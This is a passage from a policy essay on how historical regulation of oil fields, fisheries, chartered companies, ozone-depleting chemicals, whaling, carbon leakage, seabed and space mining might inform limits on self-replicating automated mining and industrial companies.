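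The commission's rules ended the race to pump oil but led companies to race to drill wells instead. If a government gave automated mining companies a quota for each mine or robot, they would probably race to build more of them, and the race would develop faster because building machines is what these companies do best. A quota based on the area of the orebody would avoid this.

The system also cost drivers money. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* describes it as a government-sponsored cartel that raised prices and moved production from low-cost producers to high-cost ones. The Cato Institute says more generally that business groups have often lobbied for such quotas. The meeting of 1,200 producers who wanted soldiers in their own oil field fits that pattern. Texas was protecting both an oil reservoir and a price, and it is hard to say which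 mattered more to the rules' supporters.

### Why companies rarely shared a field

Producers on some other fields restrained themselves. Libecap and Wiggins compared five fields in Texas and Oklahoma and found that success depended mainly on how concentrated ownership was. They measured concentration by the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same level. A field where one company has 70% of the wells and three others have 10% each counts as 1.9 companies.

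| Field | Equivalent number of equal companies | Private agreement | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | After two months | Full, without the state |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | After one month | Good until many small companies arrived |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | Full once the state stepped in |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | Full once the state stepped in |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | None until troops or federal rules arrived |

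Large companies favoured limits because much of the damage from fast pumping fell on their own land, while small ones could drain oil from under their neighbours' land. In East Texas, seven companies with 94 acres between them produced about 500 barrels per acre a day, against a field average of 10, and went to court to keep doing so. Five fields are too few to give an exact threshold, but the pattern is strong, and drilling costs and field size don't explain it.

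A better solution than quotas is *unitization*, in which one company operates the whole field and the others receive a share of the net revenue. The operator then has no reason to drill needless wells. Yet by 1947 companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) found that the main obstacle was disagreement about how much each company's land was worth. The shares had to be permanent, because once a single operator had rearranged the wells, nobody could tell whose land the oil had come from. Each company also knew more about its own land than it could prove to the others. On one Texas field, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

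Government rules had a large effect on how much oil came from unitized fields. On federal land, which covers most of Wyoming's oil, companies usually agreed to unitize before drilling. Oklahoma let the holders of 63% of the acreage force everyone else to join, but only after companies had developed the field. Texas required unanimous agreement. In 1975 fully unitized fields produced 82% of Wyoming's oil, 38% of Oklahoma's and 20% of Texas's. Most of the gap between Wyoming and Texas remained after Libecap and Wiggins accounted for field size and depletion.

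Timing explains much of this, because no company knows before drilling whether it has the best land. All of them can therefore concentrate on making the field as valuable as possible. Negotiations over older, already developed fields often broke down, even on federal land. The companies that blocked private agreements also lobbied against laws that would have overridden their objections. They sometimes had a legitimate complaint. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2000) argues that on some fields any joint plan would leave at least one owner worse off than before.

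### Canada's northern cod

Oil regulators could check the condition of a reservoir by lowering a gauge down a well, but nobody had a similarly direct way to check the cod stock off Newfoundland.

Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977, after foreign trawlers had badly depleted the northern cod. It now controlled most of the stock, employed its own scientists and set a catch limit every year. The limits were too high. The scientists overestimated how many cod there were, partly because modern trawlers could find the remaining fish and so kept catching plenty. When the scientists lowered their estimates, ministers were reluctant to make cuts that would devastate the towns that depended on cod. In 1989 the scientific advice implied a limit of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government allowed 235,000.

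In some years before northern cod collapsed, fishing boats took more than half of the cod by weight, according to The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing*. Canada banned commercial fishing for northern cod on 2 July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, as Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* describes. The government later committed C$1.9 billion to income support and retraining. It had intended the ban to last two years, but the ban lasted 32, according to Canadian Geographic.

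The Government of Canada (2024) reopened the fishery with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, or 5% to 6% of the stock. Even so, Oceana Canada objected in *Reopening northern cod fishery repeats past mistakes* that the stock was still at about 18% of its pre-collapse level. Scientists had moved the stock out of the "critical" category because a new model lowered the threshold, not because they had found more fish.

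Canada could stop the boats more easily than it could restore the fish, and it stopped them too late for the fish to recover quickly. Its experience also suggests that clear government ownership may not be enough to limit extraction in time. A state that owned an orebody might be just as slow to reduce production if its voters lived on the income from an automated mine.

### Giving each boat a share of the catch

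A catch limit for a whole fleet encourages each boat to race for fish before the fleet reaches it. A *catch share* gives each boat or company a percentage of the limit, which it can often sell. If the fish stock grows, the limit can rise and the share becomes more valuable, so the owner has a reason to want more fish in the sea.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable catch shares by 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its previous record. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, but the rate among those with catch shares was about half that of the others.

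Countries don't assign catch shares at random, so Costello and colleagues also matched fisheries that had them with similar ones that didn't. The fisheries with catch shares still had a collapse rate about seven percentage points lower. Each further year of catch shares lowered the rate by roughly another half a point, enough to cancel the upward trend seen in fisheries without them. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have been in a state of collapse by 2003.

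That result is striking, but catches are a poor measure of how many fish there are. A catch can shrink because a regulator has cut the limit or because people have started eating something else. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, studied 345 stocks with better data and found that catch shares made no difference to how close a stock was to its target size. Fisheries with catch shares had less overfishing than those that only controlled fishing effort, such as days at sea. But so did fisheries with an ordinary catch limit for the whole fleet, which suggests that the limit explains much of the difference.

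Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, tried harder to separate cause from effect. They found that fisheries that adopted catch shares were already on a different path, which could have biased earlier comparisons. They therefore looked at whether a country also used quotas for things such as forests, water or pollution, because a country that does is more likely to adopt them for fish even if its fish aren't in trouble. The test is imperfect, since such a country may also be better at enforcing its laws. On average, catch shares lowered the probability of collapse by 7% to 8%, with no visible effect for the first decade. They worked best where property rights were very secure and the fish grew quickly.

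Catch shares probably help, but less than the 2008 comparison suggested. As the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Catch Shares Fact Sheet* (2014) points out, they can't save a fishery if the total catch limit is wrong. Canada gave its large trawler companies individual quotas in the 1980s, well before the cod collapsed. For automated mines, dividing a quota among companies would stop them racing one another for ore, but someone would still have to set the total and stick to it.

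### Communities that made their own rules

The communities that Elinor Ostrom studied set their own limits. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fines an offender keeps half the money.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from long-lasting cases like this in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*:

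1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of those who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the group's right to organise itself.
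8. Where the resource is part of something larger, small groups work within larger ones.

These principles challenge the idea that people who share a resource will inevitably ruin it. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) points out that this idea depends on assumptions about what people want, what rules they live under and what the resource is like.

One of Ostrom's cases resembles the example of two mines on an aquifer. Cities and companies near Los Angeles were pumping water from the Raymond Basin faster than rain could replace it. Pasadena sued the other users in 1937. By 1944 nearly all had agreed to cut their pumping in the same proportion, and a court-appointed watermaster reported how much each one took. The users could base the cuts on a public record of past pumping, which oil companies lacked when they argued about one another's land.

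Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the principles in 2010 and found good support for them. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues examined 69 irrigation systems, fisheries and forests to see where each principle mattered. Rules that suited local conditions and shared costs in proportion to benefits were important everywhere. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones. Orebodies are stationary, so monitoring is probably the principle to start with.

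Case studies can't easily show that the principles caused the success, because a community that gets on well may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after its pasture. Laboratory experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner avoid this problem. Players who shared a resource did badly when they could fine one another but not talk, because the fines cost more than they saved. Players who could talk and chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

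The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* finds that Ostrom and Libecap reached similar conclusions about what agreement depends on: the group's characteristics, what its members know and whether the benefits are proportionate. These conditions are harder to meet when one member doubles in size every year, and a small fine for a first offence would soon stop deterring that member.

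### The East India Company

Unlike a fishing fleet, the East India Company became large enough to raise an army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and in 1765, after a series of military victories, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It could then use those taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. This is the closest historical parallel to a company that reinvests its output in more capacity, although the East India Company grew by taking wealth from people rather than producing it.

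The British government had its own interest in the company's success. From 1767 the company owed the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament held company shares. Then a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population while the company kept collecting taxes, and by 1772 the company couldn't pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and capped its dividend until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general with a council to supervise him, restricted private trading by senior officials and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India.

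The act gave ministers more information, but they couldn't do much with it. A letter took around six months to reach India and the reply took as long, so a war could be over before ministers had decided how to respond. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control that could overrule the directors, and declared that conquest in India was "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". The company made its largest conquests after that, and by the early 1800s its army had about 200,000 men.

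Parliament had more success with the company's charter, which expired every twenty years. At each renewal, Parliament could remove some of the company's privileges without proving that anyone had broken a law. In 1813 it ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India, and in 1833 it made the company stop trading. Shareholders kept a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India.

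Britain therefore took 85 years to go from the first serious regulation of the company to full control of it. The company's Indian subjects gained no control. They paid for the wars, the dividends and the transfer, but had no vote on any of them. Anyone who claims that a government has "steered" a powerful company should say who gained from it.

An automated company could report to its regulator in seconds, so distance wouldn't protect it as it protected the officials in Calcutta. Expiring charters look even more useful for automated companies. If a mining lease ran for three years instead of thirty, a government could revise the terms while the company still needed its approval. Short leases would deter investment in ordinary mines, which take decades to pay off, but they would deter it much less if the machines paid for themselves in a year or two.

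### Standard Oil

Standard Oil never ruled anyone, and American courts had jurisdiction over everything it owned until it began to expand abroad. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in Ohio in 1870, and by about 1880 it refined around 90% of the country's oil. It had efficient refineries, got secret discounts from railways and bought up its competitors. Economists still argue about how much of its market share came from lower costs and how much from unfair pressure.

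Standard Oil's first obstacle was state law, which it got around by reorganising. In 1882 its owners put their shares in companies across several states into a single trust. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust. The owners eventually reorganised the business under a company in New Jersey, which had changed its laws to allow one corporation to own others. This moved the legal address without moving the refineries, a cheap form of leakage that an automated mining company could also use.

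Congress outlawed monopolies in 1890 with the Sherman Act, but the federal government didn't sue to break up Standard Oil until 1906. In 1911, 21 years after the act, the Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil and split it into 34 companies.

By then competitors had reduced Standard Oil's share of refining to about 65%, largely by exploiting new fields in places such as Texas. The break-up also left wealth with the existing shareholders, who received stock in each new company, and Rockefeller became richer as the share prices rose. But the court did end a single management's control over most of an industry, with little loss of production.

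Breaking up an automated resource company would do even less to slow its growth. The steel company grows at 0.70 a year whatever its size, so 34 pieces of it would together grow as fast as the original, provided each got a complete set of mines, mills and robot plants. The pieces might grow faster if their owners wanted them to compete. Regulators would also have to bargain with 34 companies, and judging by the oil fields, agreement would be harder. A break-up is a reasonable way to stop one company from becoming more powerful than the government, but not a good way to limit the total amount of ore mined.

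### Conditions that favoured control

People know these cases well because they ended in a crisis or a lawsuit, or left extensive records. Ostrom looked for arrangements that had lasted, and the best fisheries data come from rich countries. Industries that a government steered quietly from the start and resources that disappeared before anyone measured them get less attention. These cases are better evidence of how regulation works or fails than of how often it works.

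Regulators who succeeded usually found something simple to check. Texas stopped inspecting thousands of wells and monitored the railways and pipelines instead, and Swiss villagers only had to count cows. An automated mine would be easier to monitor than Texas oil or Swiss grazing, because its machines would already record every tonne they moved, and an inspector could compare those records with the weight of the trains. But the hot oil law worked because the railways were separate businesses that wanted to avoid a fine. If the mining company also owned the railway and the power station, the inspector would lose those independent sources of evidence.

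Regulation also worked better when many of the people under it wanted it. Oil producers called for soldiers because a glut was ruining them, and most of Pasadena's neighbours preferred a smaller share of the water to an empty basin. Automated companies that sell steel for profit would have the same reason to accept a limit, but a company that pursued growth for its own sake would not.

Some governments that depended on an industry's income protected its growth, as Canada did, and as Britain did for decades. But Texas got more than half of its revenue from petroleum taxes and still wanted less petroleum produced, because overproduction had made the price collapse. A government that taxed an automated mine by the tonne would lose revenue whenever it slowed the mine down. If it took a share of the profits instead, it would have more reason to limit a glut.

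Governments would have much less time to regulate automated companies. East Texas went without a reliable rule for nearly four and a half years. An electrified economy with construction delays is estimated to grow at roughly 0.40 a year. At that rate, it would become nearly six times larger in the time East Texas took. In the 21 years between the Sherman Act and the break-up of Standard Oil, it would grow more than four-thousandfold if nothing else stopped it.

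Some of those delays were avoidable, though. Texas spent years in court, with more than 2,000 lawsuits by Thompson's count, partly because thousands of people had already invested in wells by the time it had to prove that its limits prevented waste. On federal land, oil companies usually agreed within about six months to share a field, because they negotiated before anyone had found oil.

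## What agreements between countries show

Texas couldn't control its oil production until Congress banned shipments of illegally produced oil across state lines. No legislature has that kind of authority over countries, so a government that wants to limit automated companies has to persuade other governments to do the same, or accept that the companies may grow abroad instead.

Binder argues that a ban on the robots would fail because "someone would say yes." If one American state banned them, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. Binder accepts that regulation would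 slow the machines down, but not that it could stop them completely.

This is a prediction about *leakage*, the movement of a regulated activity to places where the rule does not apply. Economists usually express leakage as a percentage. If a rule cuts pollution by 100 tonnes in the countries that adopt it, and pollution elsewhere rises by 14 tonnes as a result, leakage is 14% and the rule has still prevented 86 tonnes. A small percentage is less reassuring when the activity can copy itself. Suppose every country stops building automated factories except one, which has a thousandth as many as the rest combined. If its factories grow at 0.40 a year, the estimate for an electrified economy with construction delays, it will match their total in about 17 years.

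For Binder to be right, some country has to be willing to refuse an agreement or cheat on it. That country also has to be able to get the machines, chips and materials it needs, and the others have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. Past agreements give some evidence on each of these conditions, although none required countries to give up anything nearly as valuable.

### How countries stopped making CFCs

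The most successful agreement dealt with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It took a long time to get from the first warning to a worldwide ban:

- In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could reach the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.
- In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.
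- In 1985 countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.
- In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.
- In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use altogether by 2000, and set up a fund to help poorer countries.
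- In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Nobody violated the protocol on a scale that mattered, even though CFCs were cheap and easy to make.

Trade measures explain part of this. In 1990, members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and in 1993 they stopped selling to them. They also planned to refuse products that contained CFCs. This worried South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, and it joined in 1992. A country outside the agreement could still make CFCs for its own people, but it couldn't become the world's supplier.

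Payments persuaded some countries to join when trade measures might not have been enough. China and India expected to sell hundreds of millions of refrigerators at home, and both stayed out until the members agreed to pay the extra cost of switching. The fund that makes these payments has since approved more than $4 billion of projects.

The switch was cheap because chemical companies found substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them, and it stood to profit from selling the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that year that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had acted alone. Restraint was therefore close to a dominant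 strategy for the United States, the largest user of CFCs, whereas the two mines on the aquifer each gain by expanding whatever the other does. Nobody has found a substitute for growth that would let a country give up automated factories so cheaply.

The agreement also survived cheating that would have been much more dangerous in a fast-growing industry. Annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, rose by about 13,000 tonnes from around 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China the next year, when emissions were already falling. The illegal production was only a few per cent of the world's output in the 1980s, and it stayed small because a CFC plant can't build more CFC plants. An automated mining company growing at 0.40 a year would become 11 times larger in the six years the cheating went unreported.

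### Why the whaling agreement failed for forty years

The main whaling countries signed a convention in 1946, well before most large whales were gone. The commission it created set an annual limit for the Antarctic of about 16,000 "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

The International Whaling Commission set its Antarctic catch limit far too high. The limit also covered all species and all fleets together, so ships raced one another for the largest whales and switched to smaller species when those ran out. Whalers could stay within the limit while wiping out a species. Any member could exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days, and Norway and the Netherlands temporarily left in 1959 during a dispute over how to divide the catch. By the early 1970s, whalers had reduced the Antarctic blue whale from roughly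 239,000 animals to a few hundred.

The Soviet Union stayed in the International Whaling Commission but lied about its catch. It reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere between 1947 and 1973, when its fleets had killed more than 48,000. Worldwide, it left about 180,000 whales of all species out of its reports. Soviet consumers had little use for most of the catch, and crews often threw away much of each whale, but the state plan rewarded tonnage. Of the cases here, this one is closest to a company that expands for its own sake, because a fall in demand gave the fleets no reason to stop. Other countries had been discussing independent observers since the 1950s but didn't put them on the ships until 1972. The worst of the deception ended after that, although its scale became known to the rest of the world only in the 1990s, when former Soviet scientists revealed it.

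The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, so the ban cost most former whaling countries nothing. Norway objected and still hunts whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. These countries kill far fewer whales than the fleets of the 1960s did, and several whale populations have recovered strongly.

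The United States had threatened to cut Japan's share of the fish in American waters if it did not comply with the whaling ban, and Japan withdrew its objection to the ban. But American boats were already taking over those fishing grounds, and by 1988 the United States had no share left to offer Japan. Japan continued whaling under an exemption for scientific research. Such a penalty works only while the other country wants something the enforcer can withhold, and a self-sufficient automated economy might not want any such thing.

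### Barrett's small treaties

Whaling countries could leave their agreement because no court or army could make them stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that every member must find worth staying in. He concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource and would gain a lot by cooperating.

Suppose, for example, that ten identical countries share a sea that automated mines are polluting. Each unit by which a country holds back is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, including itself. Holding back by *q* units costs the country *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone holds back by one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Members of a treaty also count the benefits to one another, so in a treaty of *m* countries each holds back by *m* units.

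If one member leaves, it goes back to one unit, and the others continue with a slightly weaker treaty. The table compares the departing member's payoffs.

| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each of the ten countries gets a payoff of 9.5. A treaty joined by all ten would raise that to 50, but a country that left would get 81.5 because it would benefit from the others' restraint at almost no cost to itself. Members therefore keep leaving until only three remain. Only three would remain even if a hundred countries shared the sea, although full cooperation would then be worth far more. If only three countries share it, all of them can stay in the treaty, but it raises each one's payoff only from 2.5 to 4.5.

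Barrett reached a similar conclusion when countries could punish a defector in later years, provided that they could also renegotiate afterwards. The chance to renegotiate weakens the threat of punishment, as it did between the two mines, because carrying out the punishment hurts everybody. *Simple dynamic climate cooperation model* recounts that Kolstad and Toman later called Barrett's result the "Paradox of International Agreements".

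The number three depends on how the example models costs and benefits. Other economists have found that much larger treaties can be stable under some conditions, such as when restraint is cheaper, which fits the history of CFCs. But a country is still tempted to leave any agreement in which most of its benefit comes from what other countries do.

### Nordhaus's reply: make it costly to stay out

The ozone agreement avoided Barrett's problem partly by restricting trade. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a similar approach for greenhouse gases. Members would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a tariff of a few per cent on all imports from countries that hadn't joined.

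In the ten-country example, a member gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty. If each of the nine remaining members then imposes a tariff that costs the departing country 4, that country loses 36 and does better to stay. A country also gains by joining at every smaller size, so the treaty could grow one country at a time. If each tariff cost only 3, the loss would be 27, and members would leave the treaty of ten.

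Nordhaus did the calculation for the real world, using a model with 15 regions. In one case, the other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

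Without tariffs, no region joined at any of the carbon prices he tried. At $25, tariffs of 3% or more captured all the potential gains from cooperation. The threat of tariffs is credible because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it by forcing foreign sellers to lower their prices, whereas most other sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them.

The club works less well when it requires a higher carbon price. A price of $100 a tonne would cut emissions by 72% if everyone joined, but even a 10% tariff couldn't bring in every region. Most countries preferred to pay the tariffs, and with medium tariffs the average carbon price was lower than in a club that required $50.

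This makes a ban on automated growth hard to enforce with tariffs. A country that did not grow while its neighbours grew at 0.40 a year would have less than half their output within two years if they had started level, a greater loss than any ordinary tariff would impose. Tariffs look more useful for securing less demanding commitments, such as letting inspectors into mines or paying a small share of output into a common fund.

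Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is doubtful for large countries. His tariffs would conflict with existing trade law, so he suggests amending it. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) develops a version that gives poorer, low-emitting countries until 2055 to reach net zero and allows lower tariffs for some of them. The largest emitters would get neither concession, and only rich countries would be expected to subsidise new technology. This version is closer than Nordhaus's to the combination that worked for CFCs.

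The two approaches differ on payments between members. Nordhaus leaves them out because they can break up a coalition. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal. The ozone fund avoided this by covering the cost of particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, so members had less to bargain over. A fund for automated mining could likewise pay for inspections or water treatment.

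### Carbon leakage and Europe's border charge

Climate policy provides the best measurements of leakage. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted limits on emissions while China and India did not. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target, both without penalty.

Leakage was noticeable but modest. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with Kyoto targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon (the carbon emitted in making the imported goods) from countries without targets. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's carbon market caused leakage in manufacturing in its early years. Models of tougher policies predict more leakage. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 such studies in 2014 and found that estimates were usually between 5% and 25%, with an average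 of 14%.

These figures count against a simple version of Binder's argument, in which any rule drives an industry abroad. But Europe gave heavy industry most of its emission permits for free, so companies had little reason to leave. Ordinary steelworks also take decades to wear out and need trained workers nearby.

An automated industry could relocate much faster. In an economy that grows at 0.02 a year and loses 5% of its equipment to wear each year, about 7% of the equipment is less than a year old. At a growth rate of 0.40, more than a third is. Each year, companies would therefore decide where to put a large part of the world's industry, and they would not need to find workers there. Leakage from rules that cost automated companies a lot would probably be at least as high as the measured figures.

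The European Union has responded to the risk of leakage with a charge at its border. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied in full to imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to the price of European permits. They haven't paid anything yet, because the EU will start selling certificates for 2026 imports in February 2027. Britain plans to start its own charge in January 2027.

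The charge begins low and rises as European producers lose their free permits. Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the European benchmark for free permits is 1.4 tonnes, and a permit costs €80. In 2026 European mills keep 97.5% of their free permits, so the importer would pay for only 0.635 tonnes, or about €51 per tonne of steel. When the free permits end in 2034, the importer would pay for the full 2 tonnes, or €160.

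Importers can deduct from Europe's charge any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A foreign government can therefore collect the money itself instead of leaving it to Europe, and Turkey, for example, is setting up a carbon market. The charge gives other countries some reason to price carbon, as well as protecting European companies. But a foreign company can reduce the charge by sending Europe its cleanest steel and selling the rest elsewhere, or avoid it by turning the steel into products that aren't covered, such as washing machines. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to many such products from 2028.

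A border charge would leave a larger gap if a government used it on automated resource companies. Nordhaus points out that charges based on the carbon in imports barely affect American power stations, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A steel company that turns all its steel into more robots exports nothing. It could grow for years before selling abroad, and until then a border charge would neither raise money nor slow its growth. Tariffs on everything the country exports, or limits on what the country can buy, would affect such a company sooner.

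### Mining the international seabed

The deep seabed is a better test of who approves mining, because the rules came before the industry. Potato-sized lumps called nodules lie on the floor of the Pacific and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of humankind. No state can claim any part of it, and countries must share the financial benefits fairly. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, regulates mining there.

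The United States never joined. Its own 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters.

This hardly mattered for decades. The Authority granted contracts for exploration, and has worked on rules for commercial mining since 2014. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that many contractors have slowed exploration and attribute this to the lack of those rules. By July 2026, 46 countries were calling for a moratorium or a pause. Unfinished rules have therefore also restrained companies, at least those that want the Authority's permission.

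The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced in March 2025 that an American subsidiary would apply to the United States instead of waiting. The Authority's secretary-general replied that unilateral mining would break international law. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company's other subsidiaries were still honouring their contracts. RNZ (2025) reported that the company still intended to keep those contracts.

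It has managed to do both so far. Two of its subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal in June 2026, complaining of unfair treatment. On 18 July the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process. Later that month, the Authority's council gave one of them another five years of exclusive exploration rights because it had met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The American subsidiary is seeking permits for many of the same areas. The council again failed to finish the mining rules and will next discuss them in March 2027.

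The American process has moved faster but isn't finished. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining together. In August it found that The Metals Company's combined application contained all the required information, and it took public comments until 19 October. The company now expects NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application (Hupp, 2026, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*). Certification would not be a permit. NOAA would then have to prepare an environmental impact statement, according to the trade publication WorkBoat.

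NOAA has already certified the company's separate application for exploration alone. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the agency hadn't let the public see the relevant studies.

The United States is also selling rights in its own waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million in November for 31.5 million acres off American Samoa, or about 19 cents an acre. Three days before the auction, a judge threw out the finding that the sale was unlikely to harm protected species, but she didn't order the government to stop. *Federal judge voids species approval for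 Marianas deep-sea mining sale* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026) describes a similar ruling on 25 November about a sale off the Mariana Islands. The government had proposed to hold that sale on 16 December, but it can't lawfully do so because, as of 30 November, it hadn't published the notice required 30 days in advance.

Binder's prediction that somebody would be willing holds up well here. More than 170 members accepted a common rule, and a company found a government that had not accepted it. That government was the most powerful in the world, which makes this a harder case than that of a small country offering itself as a haven.

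It is less clear that the company can get everything else it needs. The environmental lawyer Duncan Currie told RNZ that the company would find mining very difficult even with an American permit. Hupp says the company and its offshore partner Allseas have cut the estimated cost of reaching first production from $800 million to $300 million. However, the company has only $123 million in available cash and credit. It may also have to send its first nodules to a plant in Japan, because its planned American plant depends on government support.

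Members of the Seabed Authority, including Japan, could make an American permit much less valuable by refusing to process or buy nodules that the Authority hadn't approved, as the ozone agreement's members refused CFCs. Japan's government instead plans to finance up to half of the changes that the plant needs. Members can publicly defend the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining and still undermine that right by helping an outsider sell its metal.

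### Who owns what a company digs up in space

Space has a similar rule with a larger gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other body in space. It doesn't specify whether a company can own the ore it removes. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made those resources a common heritage too, but fewer than 20 countries are members, and none of them can launch people into space on their own.

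The United States filled the gap in 2015 with a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. More than 60 countries have also signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles stating that extracting resources doesn't in itself amount to claiming territory. The accords provide for "safety zones" around each operation, where others should avoid interfering. China and Russia haven't signed the accords.

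Under these rules, a company can't buy an asteroid, but nothing clearly stops it from mining all of one. The rules therefore resemble the rule of capture that set off the race for oil in East Texas. If machines that build more machines ever reach the asteroids, these rules are the arrangement most likely to reward whoever gets there first. They would be easier to change before anyone stands to lose from the change.

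Antarctica is an encouraging precedent for acting early. Countries negotiated rules for mining there in 1988, then dropped them and agreed on a ban in 1991. No country has openly mined there since. But nobody has found a deposit worth the cost of digging through the ice, so countries have had little reason to break the ban.

### A few suppliers of chips and robots

Binder describes two great powers trying to police nearly 200 countries. If all those countries had to buy an essential machine from the same few suppliers, the two powers would need far fewer partners. Barrett's treaties of two or three members would then be large enough, if they included the right countries.

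Advanced chips come closest to this. Only ASML makes the machines that print them, and it relies on parts from companies in a few countries, including Germany and the United States. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China since 2023. ASML's machines cost very little compared with the data centres that depend on them, so a refusal to sell hurts the buyer far more than the seller. For the same reason, a determined buyer could offer many times the normal price. Unlike a tariff, a refusal brings the supplier no income, so governments would have to compel the suppliers to refuse such offers.

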